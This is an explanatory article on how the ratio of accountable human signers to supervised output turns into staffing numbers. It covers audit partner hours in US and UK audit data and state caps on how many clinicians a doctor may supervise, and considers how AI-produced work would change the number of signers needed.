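# Ratios of accountable signers to supervised output across professions

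## What a sign-off ratio is and how it becomes a number of people

In many professions, a licensed person answers for work that other people did. For instance, a partner in an accounting firm signs the opinion on a company's accounts after a team has spent months testing them. A sign-off ratio is the number of such signers per unit of work they answer for, or the inverse, the amount of work per signer. Regulators care about the ratio because a signer with too much to check will check badly, and firms care because signers are expensive. AI adds another reason to care, because where a machine can do the work but a human must still sign for it, the ratio largely determines how many paid people remain.

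An accountable signer is a named, usually licensed person who approves work and may face discipline from a licensing board or a lawsuit from a client if the work is wrong. Supervised output is the work the signer is asked to approve, whether people or machines produced it. A sign-off regime is a set of rules that forbids anyone to use the output until a signer has approved it or accepted responsibility for it.

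The signer's job differs between professions. In a US audit, the signer is the engagement partner. Under *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, colleagues may help the partner review the team's work, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. An engineer seals plans and calculations, often ones that junior staff prepared, and is responsible for them from then on. A supervising doctor, who often does not see the patient, is responsible for care that nurse practitioners or physician assistants give. A radiologist reads a scan that a technologist took and signs the report on it, including any part that a trainee or a program drafted.

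Sign-off ratios protect jobs only where software cannot supply the signature, and in these fields it mostly cannot. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), AI can draft the numbers, but under the Indian profession's rules only a human chartered accountant can certify the statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, find that many professional statutes likewise attach the duty to a registered natural person, who can oversee only a limited amount of work. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had language models rate how much of each US occupation AI could do. They told the models to credit humans with an advantage wherever a person must take responsibility for the decision and bear its consequences, even if AI did the underlying work. Their examples include an accountant certifying accounts,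 an engineer stamping plans and a chief executive presenting earnings to shareholders. In the last case custom, not law, calls for a human, whereas a sign-off regime is a legal requirement.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the human capacity to verify output and take responsibility for it will replace intelligence as the limit on economic growth. They expect firms in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people takes responsibility for the results. Whether that group shrinks depends partly on the ratio of signers to the output they supervise.

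### Four figures that pass for the same thing

Sign-off ratios come from at least four kinds of rule or measurement, one of which contains no figure, but people quote them as if they were all the same kind of figure.

A headcount cap is a legal limit on how many people one signer may supervise. Some US states set one for doctors who supervise nurse practitioners. Such a cap does not limit how much work each supervised person does. A doctor with four nurse practitioners answers for 40 visits a day if each sees 10 patients, and for 100 if each sees 25.

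A volume cap limits how many items one person may examine in a period. For example, a US rule limits people who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. This is an absolute maximum, and a laboratory must not use it as anyone's performance target. ASCT (2012), the screeners' professional society, quoted the rule in a comment to a federal advisory committee.

A measured share of hours comes from time records. If the partner booked 50 of an audit's 1,000 hours, the partner's share is 5%. These figures are valuable because they describe actual practice, but firms rarely publish them. For *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) had to submit a research proposal to the audit regulator to get its confidential data.

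Other standards of conduct set no ratio. Under the PCAOB's standard, the extent of supervision should match the risk that the accounts are materially wrong, and the audit partner also has to consider the company's size and complexity and each team member's skill. Engineers work under a comparable rule called responsible charge, which requires them to control and personally supervise the work they seal. Because these rules give no number to divide by, an estimator must find out how much work each signer supervises in practice.

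A cap is the most a signer may legally approve, while a measurement shows how much signers actually approve. Using a cap in place of a measurement underestimates the number of signers. If a law allows 40 items a day and signers average 25, dividing the workload by 40 gives over a third too few signers. The result is still useful as the smallest number of signers the law would permit. Measurements are also imperfect, because they record how much checking signers did, which may be more or less than careful checking would take.

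### The formula

Turning a ratio into a number of people takes one line:

N = Q × f × t ÷ H

N is the number of signers needed, and Q is the number of units of output in a year. The review fraction, f, is the share of those units that a signer examines, from 100% down to a small sample. A signer spends t hours on each unit examined and has H hours a year for examining.

Suppose an office issues 10,000 reports a year, a signer spends 30 minutes examining each one, and each signer has 1,500 hours a year for this work. Examining every report takes 5,000 hours, so the office needs 5,000 divided by 1,500, or about 3.3, signers.

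The World Health Organization's guide to staffing clinics, *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual, 2nd edition*, uses the same principle, which WHO notes had long been familiar in business before health services tried it in the late 1990s. *The cost of health workforce gaps and inequitable distribution*, a study of Ghana's health service, lays out the steps. Planners divide a worker's available time in a year by the time one task takes. The result is the standard workload, the amount one person could do in a year. They then divide the year's tasks by the standard workload. In the toy office, the standard workload is the sign-off ratio, 3,000 reports per signer, and 10,000 ÷ 3,000 is again 3.3. The health method doesn't need f, because staff have to attend to every patient.

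Ghana's procedure also shows where H and t come from. To get available time, planners took the working days in a year and subtracted annual leave, public holidays, average sick leave, maternity leave and training. For a signer, using invented figures, 260 weekdays less 45 for all of those leaves 215 days, or 1,720 hours at eight hours a day. Meetings, records and clients might take another 220 hours, which reduces H to 1,500. The Ghanaian planners instead left such duties inside the available time and afterwards multiplied the staff number by an allowance factor. On 1,720 hours the office needs 2.9 signers, and an allowance factor of about 1.15 brings that back to 3.3. Either method works, but using both counts those duties twice.

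The planners wanted t to be the time that a trained and well-motivated person needs to do the task to an acceptable professional standard in local conditions. A group of practitioners at one facility wrote down their tasks and times, the next facility's group corrected the list, and so on until they nearly agreed. Where they still differed, observers discreetly timed the work. This method gives the time needed to do the job properly, which can be longer than the time people take. Practitioners who know that the answer will set their own staffing also have some reason to be generous. Another way to estimate t is from a volume cap. A cap of 100 slides in an eight-hour day gives 4.8 minutes a slide, the value that the US regulator of medical devices used to count screeners' workload (FDA, 2016). New York's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (Wadsworth Center, 2026) scales the cap by hours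 worked, so four hours at the microscope allow 50 slides and the time per slide stays the same. Because 4.8 minutes is the shortest average the law permits, it tends to understate the time screeners typically take.

Changing one term of the toy example at a time gives a feel for what each does.

| What changes | Calculation | Signers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500 | 3.3 |
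| Ten times as many reports | 100,000 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500 | 33.3 |
| The signer examines one report in ten | 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 1,500 | 0.3 |
| Each report takes 6 minutes | 10,000 × 1 × 0.1 ÷ 1,500 | 0.7 |
| The signer has 1,000 hours a year | 10,000 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 | 5.0 |

Because the terms multiply, an increase in output can offset faster review. Reviewing ten times as many reports at 6 minutes each takes 6.7 signers, double the original number, even though each signer works five times as fast. So the layer of underwriters that Catalini and colleagues describe shrinks only if f × t falls by a larger factor than Q rises (with H unchanged). They expect pressure in that direction because they think firms will find it profitable to release output that nobody has verified.

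A fractional result such as 3.3 signers makes sense for a whole country or for a firm that can hire part-time. It makes less sense if the 10,000 reports come from 20 small offices and the rules require a signer in each. Each office then has 500 reports a year, which take 250 hours to examine, a sixth of one signer's 1,500 hours. The offices still need 20 signers in total, not the 3.3 that the formula gives.

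Lawmakers can influence f and t through the wording of a rule, but many leave both open. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, sorts recent US laws and bills on human review of AI into four types. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, which sets neither f nor t. Khan warns that under the least demanding rules even a cursory look can become an escape clause. Other bills give workers the right to override the machine, which is worth little unless they have time to use it. A California bill would require anyone reviewing an algorithm's advice on hiring or firing to gather independent evidence, which makes t long. An Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform at all, so people continue to do that work and the formula does not apply.

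When t is very short, the signer stays on the payroll but does little checking. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that current laws require a human to be present but do little to ensure that the human can oversee anything, which leaves that person as a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company reached a civil settlement, while the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. Clients may not notice the lack of checking. *The Institutional Window* (2026) opens with a structural engineer who signs off a load calculation that AI produced. The building's owner cannot tell from the document whether the engineer could have caught an error.

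### Staff per signer and output per signer

The easiest mistake to make with these figures is to read a ratio of people as a ratio of output. Go back to the office with 10,000 reports, and suppose that each report takes six hours to write. At 1,500 hours a year that is 40 writers, each producing 250 reports, and the office has 12 staff per signer. It also has 3,000 reports per signer. The two figures describe the same office, and a simple identity links them:

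output per signer = staff per signer × output per member of staff

If software writes the reports, staff per signer drops from 12 to zero, but output per signer stays at 3,000 because the signer still spends half an hour on each report. If cheap drafting then brings in ten times as many reports, the office needs 33 signers. Someone who applied the old ratio would reason that the software does the work of 40 people, that 40 people need 3.3 signers, and would end up 30 signers short. Total employment in the office would fall from about 43 to 33, much less than the loss of every writer suggests.

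Ide and Talamàs (2023) model a version of this ratio in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. Less knowledgeable workers take on problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to an expert. The number of workers per expert, n, satisfies h × n × (1 − z) = 1, where h is the share of the expert's time that one request takes and z is the share of problems that workers solve alone. If a request takes a tenth of the expert's time and workers solve half their problems, one expert can support 20 workers. If workers solve nine in ten, the expert can support 100. The workers may be AI agents, so n can be 100 even if the expert has no human staff.

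Their 1 − z resembles the review fraction f, but it falls as the workers get better, and this difference matters a great deal for employment. Under a rule that a signer must examine everything, f stays at 100% however good the machine becomes, and only a shorter t can reduce the number of signers per report.

The signer time t may also change when software replaces staff. An audit partner spends part of their supervision time telling team members what their tasks are for and what to look out for, and some of that time may disappear along with the team. But the partner also relies on experienced colleagues to review the juniors' work first. If those colleagues go too, either the partner does their checking or nobody does. A t measured at a fully staffed firm could therefore be too high or too low for an automated one.

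Headcount caps are the hardest ratios to apply to a program. A limit of four nurse practitioners per doctor has no clear meaning when the program can run as one copy or a thousand. To use such a cap, an estimator has to go back through the identity and find how many patients those four people saw in a year.

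## Starting from hours: how much of an audit the signing partner does

Audit firms record their hours by client and rank, so auditing is one of the few professions where an estimator can measure how much work a signer covers instead of inferring it from a legal cap. Dividing an audit's total hours by the signing partner's hours gives the hours of work per hour of the signer's time, though deciding whose hours to count is harder than the division.

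### Who signs and who reviews

On the audit of a US public company, two partners must be satisfied before the firm issues its opinion. The engagement partner, or lead partner, runs the audit and answers for all of it, including the testing that juniors did. The review partner, whom the PCAOB calls the engagement quality reviewer, is not part of the audit team. According to the PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), the reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgments and conclusions and decides whether to approve the report's release. Reviewers must know enough to have led the audit, but they need far less time because they answer only for their own evaluation.

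Under rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, both partners must leave a client after five years in a row and stay away for another five. A partner's hours change in a regular way over those five years, which matters when measuring them.

### The confidential records

Gipper and colleagues used the PCAOB's confidential data on clients of six large firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC) from 2008 to 2014. Their sample of 17,903 client-years (one company's audit in one year) covers about 46% of the companies registered with the SEC, the US securities regulator, but 85% of the market value, so it leans towards large companies.

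The median lead partner spent 293 hours on an audit, which was 4.5% of total hours for the median client. That is one hour in about 22, so other people work about 21 hours for each hour the signing partner works. The median review partner spent 51 hours. The two medians add up to 344 hours, close to the median of 358 for all partners on an audit, including tax and IT partners. This comparison is loose because the PCAOB collected the all-partner figure only up to 2011 and the lead partner's own hours only from 2012.

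In the same data, the average lead partner managed 23,446 staff hours over a whole year, served about two public companies and five other clients such as private companies and charities, and spent 62% of available time on billable work. A quarter of partners managed fewer than 15,000 hours, and a quarter managed more than 28,900.

These figures can be checked against each other. If lead partners do 4.5% of the work, then 23,446 hours of work include about 1,055 of the partner's own. A partner who bills 62% of an 1,800-hour year works 1,116 hours, within 6% of the first answer. That agreement depends on the length of the year, though. Gipper and colleagues explain that a firm might count 60 hours a week as available in the busy season and 40 in the rest of the year. With 13 weeks at 60 hours and 33 at 40, a partner has 2,100 available hours and bills 1,302 of them. Reviewing colleagues' audits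 could account for much of the difference. The average partner also reviews just under five audits a year, which at 51 hours each is about 245 hours (probably less, as most of the five are not audits of public companies). With either year length, H, the hours a signer has for this work, is roughly 1,000 to 1,300 a year, well below the 1,500 in the toy office.

### Medians of ratios and ratios of medians

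The 4.5% is for a median client, so applying it to a whole country's audits could give a wrong estimate. Three hypothetical audits show why.

| Audit | Total hours | Lead partner's hours | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 320 | 8% |
| B | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| C | 40,000 | 1,200 | 3% |

Across the three audits, the partner's median share of hours is 5%. Dividing the median partner hours (320) by the median total hours (5,000) gives 6.4%. Dividing all partner hours (1,770) by all audit hours (49,000) gives 3.6%. Only the 3.6% figure gives the right number of partners for the three audits, because it weights each audit by its hours. Using 5% would give 2,450 partner hours, 38% too many.

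Older data suggest that the partner's share of audit hours changes little with the size of the client. Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, studied 249 audits that one large firm carried out between 1986 and 1989 and sorted them into ten groups by the client's assets. Partners did 7% of the hours in the smallest group and 5% or 6% in the other nine. Their share of the hours in all ten groups combined was 5.3%, which was also the median of the ten groups' shares.

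The partner's hours per audit, however, ranged from an average of 19 in the smallest group to 293 in the largest (by coincidence the same number as in the later study). A figure for hours per audit is therefore useful only for clients of similar size, while the share of hours applies better across sizes.

### Figures from 2024 to 2026

Gipper and colleagues' newest data are now twelve years old. More recent numbers exist for the UK, where audit firms voluntarily give their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a standard set of measures. The FRC's *Firm Metrics July 2026* (2026) covers twelve firms, with reporting years ending between June 2025 and May 2026.

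At those firms, partners did between 4% and 6.7% of the hours across all audits. On audits of what UK law calls public interest entities, such as listed companies, the range was 4% to 12%, with the highest share at a small firm, Johnston Carmichael. The British measure counts every partner on an audit, plus directors with the authority to sign, so it is best compared with the American figure for all partners. That figure is about 5.5% (4.5% scaled up by 358/293), in the middle of the British range for all audits. The largest firms' shares barely changed over three years. Deloitte reported 4.4%, 4.4% and 4.3%, and EY reported 4% each year.

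The FRC also publishes the number of audit staff per partner, which ranges from 8.9 to 19.2. It fell from 22.6 to 19.2 over three years at KPMG and rose from 17 to 19 at PwC. KPMG warns that firms count offshore staff and IT auditors differently, which affects the ratio.

A third British measure, which the firms call utilisation, is easy to confuse with the American 62%. The American figure is billable time divided by available time. The British one is hours worked divided by contracted hours, and for partners and directors it was above 100% at eleven of the twelve firms, reaching 129% at one. An EY partner on a 40-hour contract would work 48 hours a week at EY's average of 120%. Deriving H from this measure also requires knowing how many of those hours go to clients.

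The public US numbers are ratios of people. PwC's *Our focus on audit quality* (2026) gives one engagement leader to 13.9 other audit team members at its American firm. A year earlier, PwC's *2025 Audit Quality Report* (2025) gave one partner or managing director to 12.8 others. The two reports word the ratio differently, so the rise may partly reflect a change of definition. Either number fits the older data well, because 23,446 managed hours is the work of 13 people at 1,800 hours each.

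### The American rule that would have published hours

The US came close to having much better data. On 21 November 2024 the PCAOB adopted a rule that would have required firms auditing the larger listed companies to publish figures in eight areas, including senior staff's workload and the hours of partners and managers relative to those of junior staff. For most areas, firms would have had to report both a firm-wide average and a figure for each audit.

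The PCAOB argued that investors vote on whether to keep an auditor but cannot easily observe what the auditor does. Large firms already publish some numbers, but each picks its own definitions, can drop a measure at any time, and generally publishes nothing about individual audits. Robert Conway, a retired KPMG partner who had also worked at the PCAOB, argued in a letter reported by Going Concern, an accounting news site, that the large firms staff audits with inexperienced people while heavy workloads leave partners and managers too little time to supervise them. He estimated that audit staff below manager had on average only 1.3 years of experience after qualifying. He wanted the figures published so that a company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its auditor, could ask for an explanation of any that looked bad.

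The firms and their associations opposed the rule. The Center for Audit Quality (2025), which represents US public company auditors, told the SEC that investors would misread the figures and that the costs would far exceed the benefits. It also feared that plaintiffs' lawyers would use the numbers in lawsuits, a risk the PCAOB had acknowledged. In the Center's survey of 250 audit committee members, 59% said they already had all the information they needed and 36% said they had most of it. The PCAOB replied that 27% of the same people also wanted to know more about how their audit was being done or about audit firms. Conway pointed out that the rule's main opponents were the biggest firms and bodies they help to fund. Its supporters included unions, consumer groups and the Council of Institutional Investors.

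The worry about misreading is partly justified for partner hours in particular. The PCAOB conceded that unusually high involvement by senior people could mean that an audit was complex or ran into unexpected problems. One commenter also objected that basing the figures on hours would shift attention from whether the work was effective to how long it took.

The rule needed the SEC's approval and never got it. The PCAOB withdrew it, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (11 February 2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the board did so after talks with the SEC, whose outlook had changed sharply under the Trump administration, and that the project stayed on the board's agenda. But Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the PCAOB, called the disclosures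 "almost certainly dead" in Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms, PCAOB withdraws transparency rules*.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have shown how much of an audit the signing partner does. It combined the hours of every partner and manager who worked on the audit. It also left out the review partner's hours, because the PCAOB thought them too few to affect the result and did not want readers to mistake reviewers for members of the team.

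### Whether more partner time makes a better audit

If a partner's hours had no effect on the quality of an audit, firms could cut them and one signer could cover much more work. Comparing audits with many partner hours to audits with few doesn't show whether the hours affect quality, because difficult audits take more hours. In Gipper and colleagues' data on companies that switched audit firms, the new firm worked roughly 10% more total hours in the first year than it otherwise would have, and PCAOB inspectors were about 11 percentage points more likely to find a deficiency. The deficiencies presumably arose because the new auditor was still learning the client, not because it worked more hours.

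A comparison of the six British firms that the FRC inspects every year runs into the same difficulty.

| Firm | Partners' share of audit hours | Staff per partner | Partners' and directors' hours worked, as % of contract | Inspected audits graded good or needing limited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDO | 5.7% | 14.2 | 115% | 50% |
| Deloitte | 4.3% | 15 | 117% | 90% |
| EY | 4% | 19 | 120% | 90% |
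| Forvis Mazars | 4.5% | 14 | 114% | 70% |
| KPMG | 6% | 19.2 | 115% | 95% |
| PwC | 4% | 19 | 123% | 89% |

The two firms with the highest partner shares have the best and the worst inspection results, and the two whose partners work the longest hours have good ones. Six firms are too few to establish anything, and they differ in many ways besides partner time. The FRC cautions that its measures have no mechanical link to audit quality.

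The five-year rotation gives a better test because it changes a partner's hours on the same client for reasons that have little to do with how hard the audit is. In Gipper and colleagues' data, the lead partner's hours were highest in the first year with a client. By the fifth year they were about 15% lower than in the third and 18% lower than in the first. At the median of 293 hours, a 15% drop is about 44 hours.

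The researchers then looked for a matching decline in quality, using measures such as unusual gaps between a company's profits and its cash flow, accounts that the company later had to restate, and deficiencies that inspectors found. None of the measures clearly worsened as the partner's term went on. Companies did announce corrections to earlier accounts more often soon after a new partner arrived, which fits the idea that a newcomer spots old errors. The rate averaged 6% and was about half a percentage point higher for each year nearer the start of the term.

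Gipper and colleagues argue that their tests were sensitive enough to find a decline. That is convincing for the gap between profits and cash, where they could have detected a change worth 0.07% of a company's assets per year, but less so for inspections, where the test covered only 1,560 audits. Their best estimate is that the chance of a PCAOB finding rose by 0.6 percentage points with each year of the partner's term. The margin of error extends to a rise of about 2.3 points a year, or nine points between the first year and the fifth, against an average of 34%. When they counted only major findings from the firms' own internal inspections, the rise was 0.8 points a year on a base of 8.8%. This just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they hesitate to read much into it.

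The audits on which lead partners spent less time may also have had help from other partners. Total partner hours rose a little in the fifth year, probably because the next partner had started to shadow the outgoing one. A partner who has known a client for four years can also do the same job in less time. So the study supports the fairly narrow claim that experienced partners can cut their hours on familiar clients by about 15% without obvious damage.

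Some partners leave a client before their five years are up for reasons such as retirement, promotion or a move to another office. In their last year with the client, these partners spent about 11% fewer hours than usual for that point in the term, and the accounts needed later correction 2.1 percentage points more often, against an average of 17%. Partners whose early departure had no such explanation spent about 7% fewer hours, and the accounts needed correction 2.6 points more often. Only the second increase is statistically significant, and Gipper and colleagues conclude that poor audits lead firms to move partners off early, while explained departures follow no drop in quality. But the two increases are nearly the same size and the estimate for explained departures is noisier, so it remains possible that partners who are winding down miss things.

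The evidence on workload is even weaker than the evidence on hours spent on a single audit. Conway's letter relies on his long experience and his own estimates. At PwC's American firm, the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency fell from 16% to 9% in a year, even as the number of staff per leader apparently rose. That result covers only one firm and one year.

### What the hours leave out

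Hours include planning and meetings that a count of documents would miss. They grow with the size of the job, but less reliably with its risk. When a firm raised a client's risk rating by one step on a five-step scale, total hours on the audit rose by about 3%, but the lead partner's hours rose by only about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. People below the partner seem to do most of the extra checking.

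Managers do much of the checking in an audit, so a figure for the signing partner alone leaves them out. In the audits that Bell and colleagues studied, managers worked two to three times as many hours as partners at every size of client. For the largest clients, partners averaged 293 hours and managers 685, out of 5,700. Partners did 5% of the work, and partners and managers together did 17%. On bigger audits, seniors, the next rank down, also spent much of their time supervising.

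The law requires the partner's signature but specifies much less about how many managers must support the partner. If a firm automated the testing and also let the managers go, and the partner took over all their hours, the partner would need 978 hours for one of those large audits instead of 293. With 1,116 hours a year for clients, the partner could do one such audit a year instead of three or four. The 978 hours is an upper bound, since the managers spent some of their time running a team that would no longer exist. But anyone who uses 293 hours in an estimate is assuming that someone or something still does the managers' review.

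The partner also spends some of the 293 hours on things other than examining the team's work, such as talking to the client's directors, and time records of this kind do not separate the two. For output that a machine produces, 293 partner hours per audit is still a more useful ratio than 22 hours of work per partner hour. The second ratio loses its meaning once software does most of the 22 hours of work in minutes, but a company's accounts still need one opinion a year.

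## Starting from a legal headcount cap: doctors who supervise other clinicians

Auditing has time records, but for doctors who supervise other clinicians, an estimator usually first finds a legal cap on how many people one doctor may supervise. California, for instance, lets a doctor supervise up to eight physician assistants. A cap gives only the fewest signers the law would allow. A realistic estimate also depends on how many people doctors actually supervise and what share of those people's work they check.

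### Who supervises whom

Three groups of American clinicians do work that a doctor may have to answer for. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with further training who examine patients, make diagnoses, order tests and prescribe. Physician assistants, or PAs, train in general medicine and do much of the same work. According to a staff analysis of a bill about PAs, the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1501* (2025), a PA in California may make any clinical decision that a doctor can, within the limits of a written agreement with a supervising doctor. Nationally, 55% of PAs work in doctors' offices and 26% in hospitals. Nurse anesthetists give anesthetics and stay with the patient throughout the operation, often while an anesthesiologist (a doctor) oversees several operating rooms.

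State law determines whether a doctor is accountable for other clinicians' work. According to *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the doctor keeps ultimate responsibility for the patient's care where state law requires supervision. Where the law lets a nurse practitioner practice independently, the nurse practitioner is the accountable signer and has no supervising doctor.

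### What a supervising doctor has to do

Besides capping headcount, supervision rules mostly impose duties that take up the doctor's time, and states differ more in these duties than in the size of the cap.

Supervision usually starts with a written agreement. In California, the agreement for a physician assistant (PA) lists the services the PA may perform, the drugs and devices the PA may order, and how the doctor will supervise the PA and judge competence. Some states require an agreement covering everything an advanced practice nurse does, while others require one only for prescribing or a few other functions, according to *Nurse Scope of Practice and Collaborative Agreements* (Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh, 2025), a paper from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group.

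Under AAFP's guidelines, the doctor or a stand-in from the same specialty must also be reachable, in person or electronically, whenever the supervised clinician is seeing patients at another site. This may take no time on a quiet day. AAFP advises doctors to supervise only within their own field, so a geriatrician should not supervise someone who mostly treats children. This makes supervising doctors harder to pool than the formula assumes.

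In AAFP's list, one state requires monthly contact between a PA and the doctor, and another requires weekly meetings. The time a doctor spends in meetings grows with the number of people supervised, regardless of how many patients they see.

Finally, the doctor may have to read and co-sign some of the charts (visit records). The share of charts reviewed is the review fraction, f, which state law often doesn't set. KFF, a health policy research organization, found in *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021) that 36 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, D.C.) let each practice decide on co-signing for PAs.

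As an invented example, suppose a doctor supervises eight PAs who each see 4,000 patients a year, and that reading and signing a chart takes three minutes. The doctor also meets each PA for half an hour a week, 48 weeks a year, which takes 192 hours a year in total.

| Share of charts co-signed | Charts a year | Hours on charts | Hours including meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,000 | 1,600 | 1,792 |
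| 20% | 6,400 | 320 | 512 |
| 10% | 3,200 | 160 | 352 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 192 |

All four doctors supervise eight people. One of them has more supervision than a full-time job can hold, and another does it in about four hours a week. (Deciding on f is harder still when a doctor reviews prescriptions that AI wrote.)

### Which states set a cap, and what they count

The published counts of state caps are old. A February 2020 chart from AAPA, the physician assistants' professional body, lists 14 jurisdictions that let a doctor work with an unlimited number of PAs. KFF's table lists 15 as of 4 June 2021, which leaves 36 that still set a limit. Since then, California has doubled its limit, and other states have dropped supervision for experienced PAs altogether. AAPA (2026) counted more than 30 state legislative wins by late August of this year, though these cover all kinds of rules on PAs, not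 only ratios. The current statute is therefore a better source for a particular state's limit.

The chart also shows that states can set a cap and a co-signing rule independently. In 2020 Texas limited the number of PAs per doctor but left co-signing to the practice, while Tennessee had no limit on PAs but allowed less freedom over who signed what. Despite having no cap, Tennessee may well have required more of doctors' time.

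States also count differently. *How Many NPs Can a Physician Supervise?*, a guide by the company Single Aim Health that is useful mainly for finding the right statute, describes the main variants. Some states count heads. Others count full-time equivalents or weekly hours, so two half-time nurse practitioners use one place instead of two. Some count nurse practitioners and PAs together, so each PA a doctor supervises leaves less room for nurse practitioners. In a clinic where everybody works half-time, a cap of four full-time equivalents would allow eight clinicians, twice as many as a cap of four heads.

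Under California's current law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), a doctor "shall not supervise more than eight physician assistants at any one time". Read literally, this would let a doctor supervise eight PAs in the morning and eight others in the evening.

California also treats nurse practitioners differently from PAs. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Healthcare Workforce Shortages* (2025), a 2020 law created two new categories of nurse practitioner. Those in the first may work without supervision in settings such as hospitals and clinics, and after at least three years they can apply for the second, which allows independent practice anywhere. Joining either category is voluntary, and nurse practitioners who don't join stay under the old rules. So one Californian clinic could have supervised PAs, supervised nurse practitioners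 and independent nurse practitioners, all seeing similar patients.

Missouri is among the strictest states for nurse practitioners. According to the American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025), they must keep a collaborative arrangement with a doctor for their entire career, with further restrictions on the supervision ratio, chart review and prescribing controlled drugs. New York stops requiring a written agreement after 3,600 hours of practice, about two years' work. The state's 2025 budget extended that exemption to July 2026.

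AMA's *Scope of Practice 2025 State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes a 2025 North Carolina law that created a category of "team-based" PAs, who no longer need a supervising doctor. To qualify, PAs need more than 4,000 hours of clinical experience and more than 1,000 in their specialty. They must still collaborate with the rest of the team, but the practice decides how much. The practice must be mostly owned by doctors, or be a hospital, clinic or similar facility where doctors take a meaningful part in the care. Doctors are still involved, but the law no longer ties each of these PAs to a particular doctor, so a ratio would be hard to define.

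### Why California went from four to eight

California raised its limit from four to eight in stages. Until 2020 a doctor could supervise at most four PAs. During the Covid-19 pandemic the governor allowed the state to waive licensing rules, and it waived both the limit and the requirement for an agreement. In 2023 the legislature allowed eight, but only if all the PAs did nothing except home health evaluations. AB 1501, which the governor signed on 1 October 2025, raised the limit to eight in every setting from 1 January 2026.

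There is no sign that anyone derived either number from evidence. AB 1501 was mainly a routine bill to renew two licensing boards and raise their fees. The Senate's staff analysis mentions the new ratio in one background sentence and cites no study of how patients fared under a limit of four, a limit of eight or the pandemic waiver. The bill did call for a study, but of practice agreements. The California Academy of Physician Assistants supported the bill, nobody registered opposition to the final version, and it passed the Assembly by 75 votes to 1. Eight was probably attractive because the law already allowed that many for home visits.

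The change halves the minimum number of supervising doctors calculated from the cap. California has over 18,000 licensed PAs. If all of them worked at the same time, they would have needed at least 4,500 supervising doctors in 2025, but only 2,250 in 2026. The actual number of supervising doctors may not have changed. If most of them supervised only one or two PAs before, the old cap was not limiting them.

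### Removing the doctor instead of raising the cap

Many states have not changed the cap but have ended or reduced the doctor's role for clinicians with enough experience. The table lists laws that the American Medical Association (AMA) tracked in 2025, laws from its *State Advocacy Update* (2026), and New York's exemption.

| State | Clinicians | Hours of practice required | What the clinician may then do |
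|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Nurse practitioners | 3,600 | Work without a written agreement |
| Maine | PAs | 4,000 | Work without a practice agreement |
| New Jersey | Nurse practitioners in primary or behavioral care | 5,000 | Prescribe independently |
| Virginia | PAs | 5,400 (three years of 1,800) in their specialty | Practice independently |
| South Dakota | PAs | 6,000 | Work without the required collaboration with a doctor |
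| Oklahoma | Nurse practitioners and PAs | 6,240 | Prescribe most drugs without a doctor's supervision |

These thresholds seem to come from counting working years and from bargaining. Oklahoma's 6,240 hours is exactly three years of 40-hour weeks. South Dakota's bill began at 2,080 hours, or one such year. The legislature had rejected similar bills three years in a row before it passed one with nearly three times as many hours.

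Exempting PAs from supervision after a few years greatly reduces the number of doctors a cap requires. Suppose that a state has 6,000 PAs with 30-year careers, spread evenly over those years, and that supervision ends after three. Only 600 of them need a supervisor. With a cap of four PAs per doctor, the legal minimum is 150 doctors, compared with 1,500 if all 6,000 PAs needed supervision.

It also changes who the accountable signer is. AAPA's *PA Practice Modernization* lists goals that include an end to ratio limits, co-signing rules set by each practice, and laws that make PAs responsible for the care they provide. If a practice with one doctor and eight PAs moved to such a system, it would go from one accountable signer to nine, each answering for far fewer patients. Loosening supervision of people therefore tends to increase the number of signers. The raising and removal of caps across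 the country isn't a sign that one person can safely sign for more of other people's work, because lawmakers in many states have instead decided that the supervised clinicians can sign for themselves.

The AMA opposes most of these bills and regards them as a threat to patients. In 2025 it and state medical associations helped defeat more than 150 bills that would have widened the powers of non-doctors, including 22 of at least 30 that would have weakened supervision of PAs. In 2026 Kentucky gave PAs wider prescribing powers and Kansas gave them the title "physician associate", but both states kept supervision. AAPA replies that the country is short of health workers. It cites polls in which 92% of American adults agreed that PAs should help fill the gap and 91% agreed that states should update the laws.

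Both associations have a financial interest in the outcome, and neither the AMA's warnings nor AAPA's polls measure what happens to patients. The best evidence on whether supervision ratios matter comes from anesthesia.

### Medicare's limit of four operations

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, pays an anesthesiologist for "medical direction" of colleagues only if the doctor directs no more than four operations at once. The regulation, which FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* (2025) reproduces, gives no reason for choosing four. It does list seven duties that the doctor must perform for each patient:

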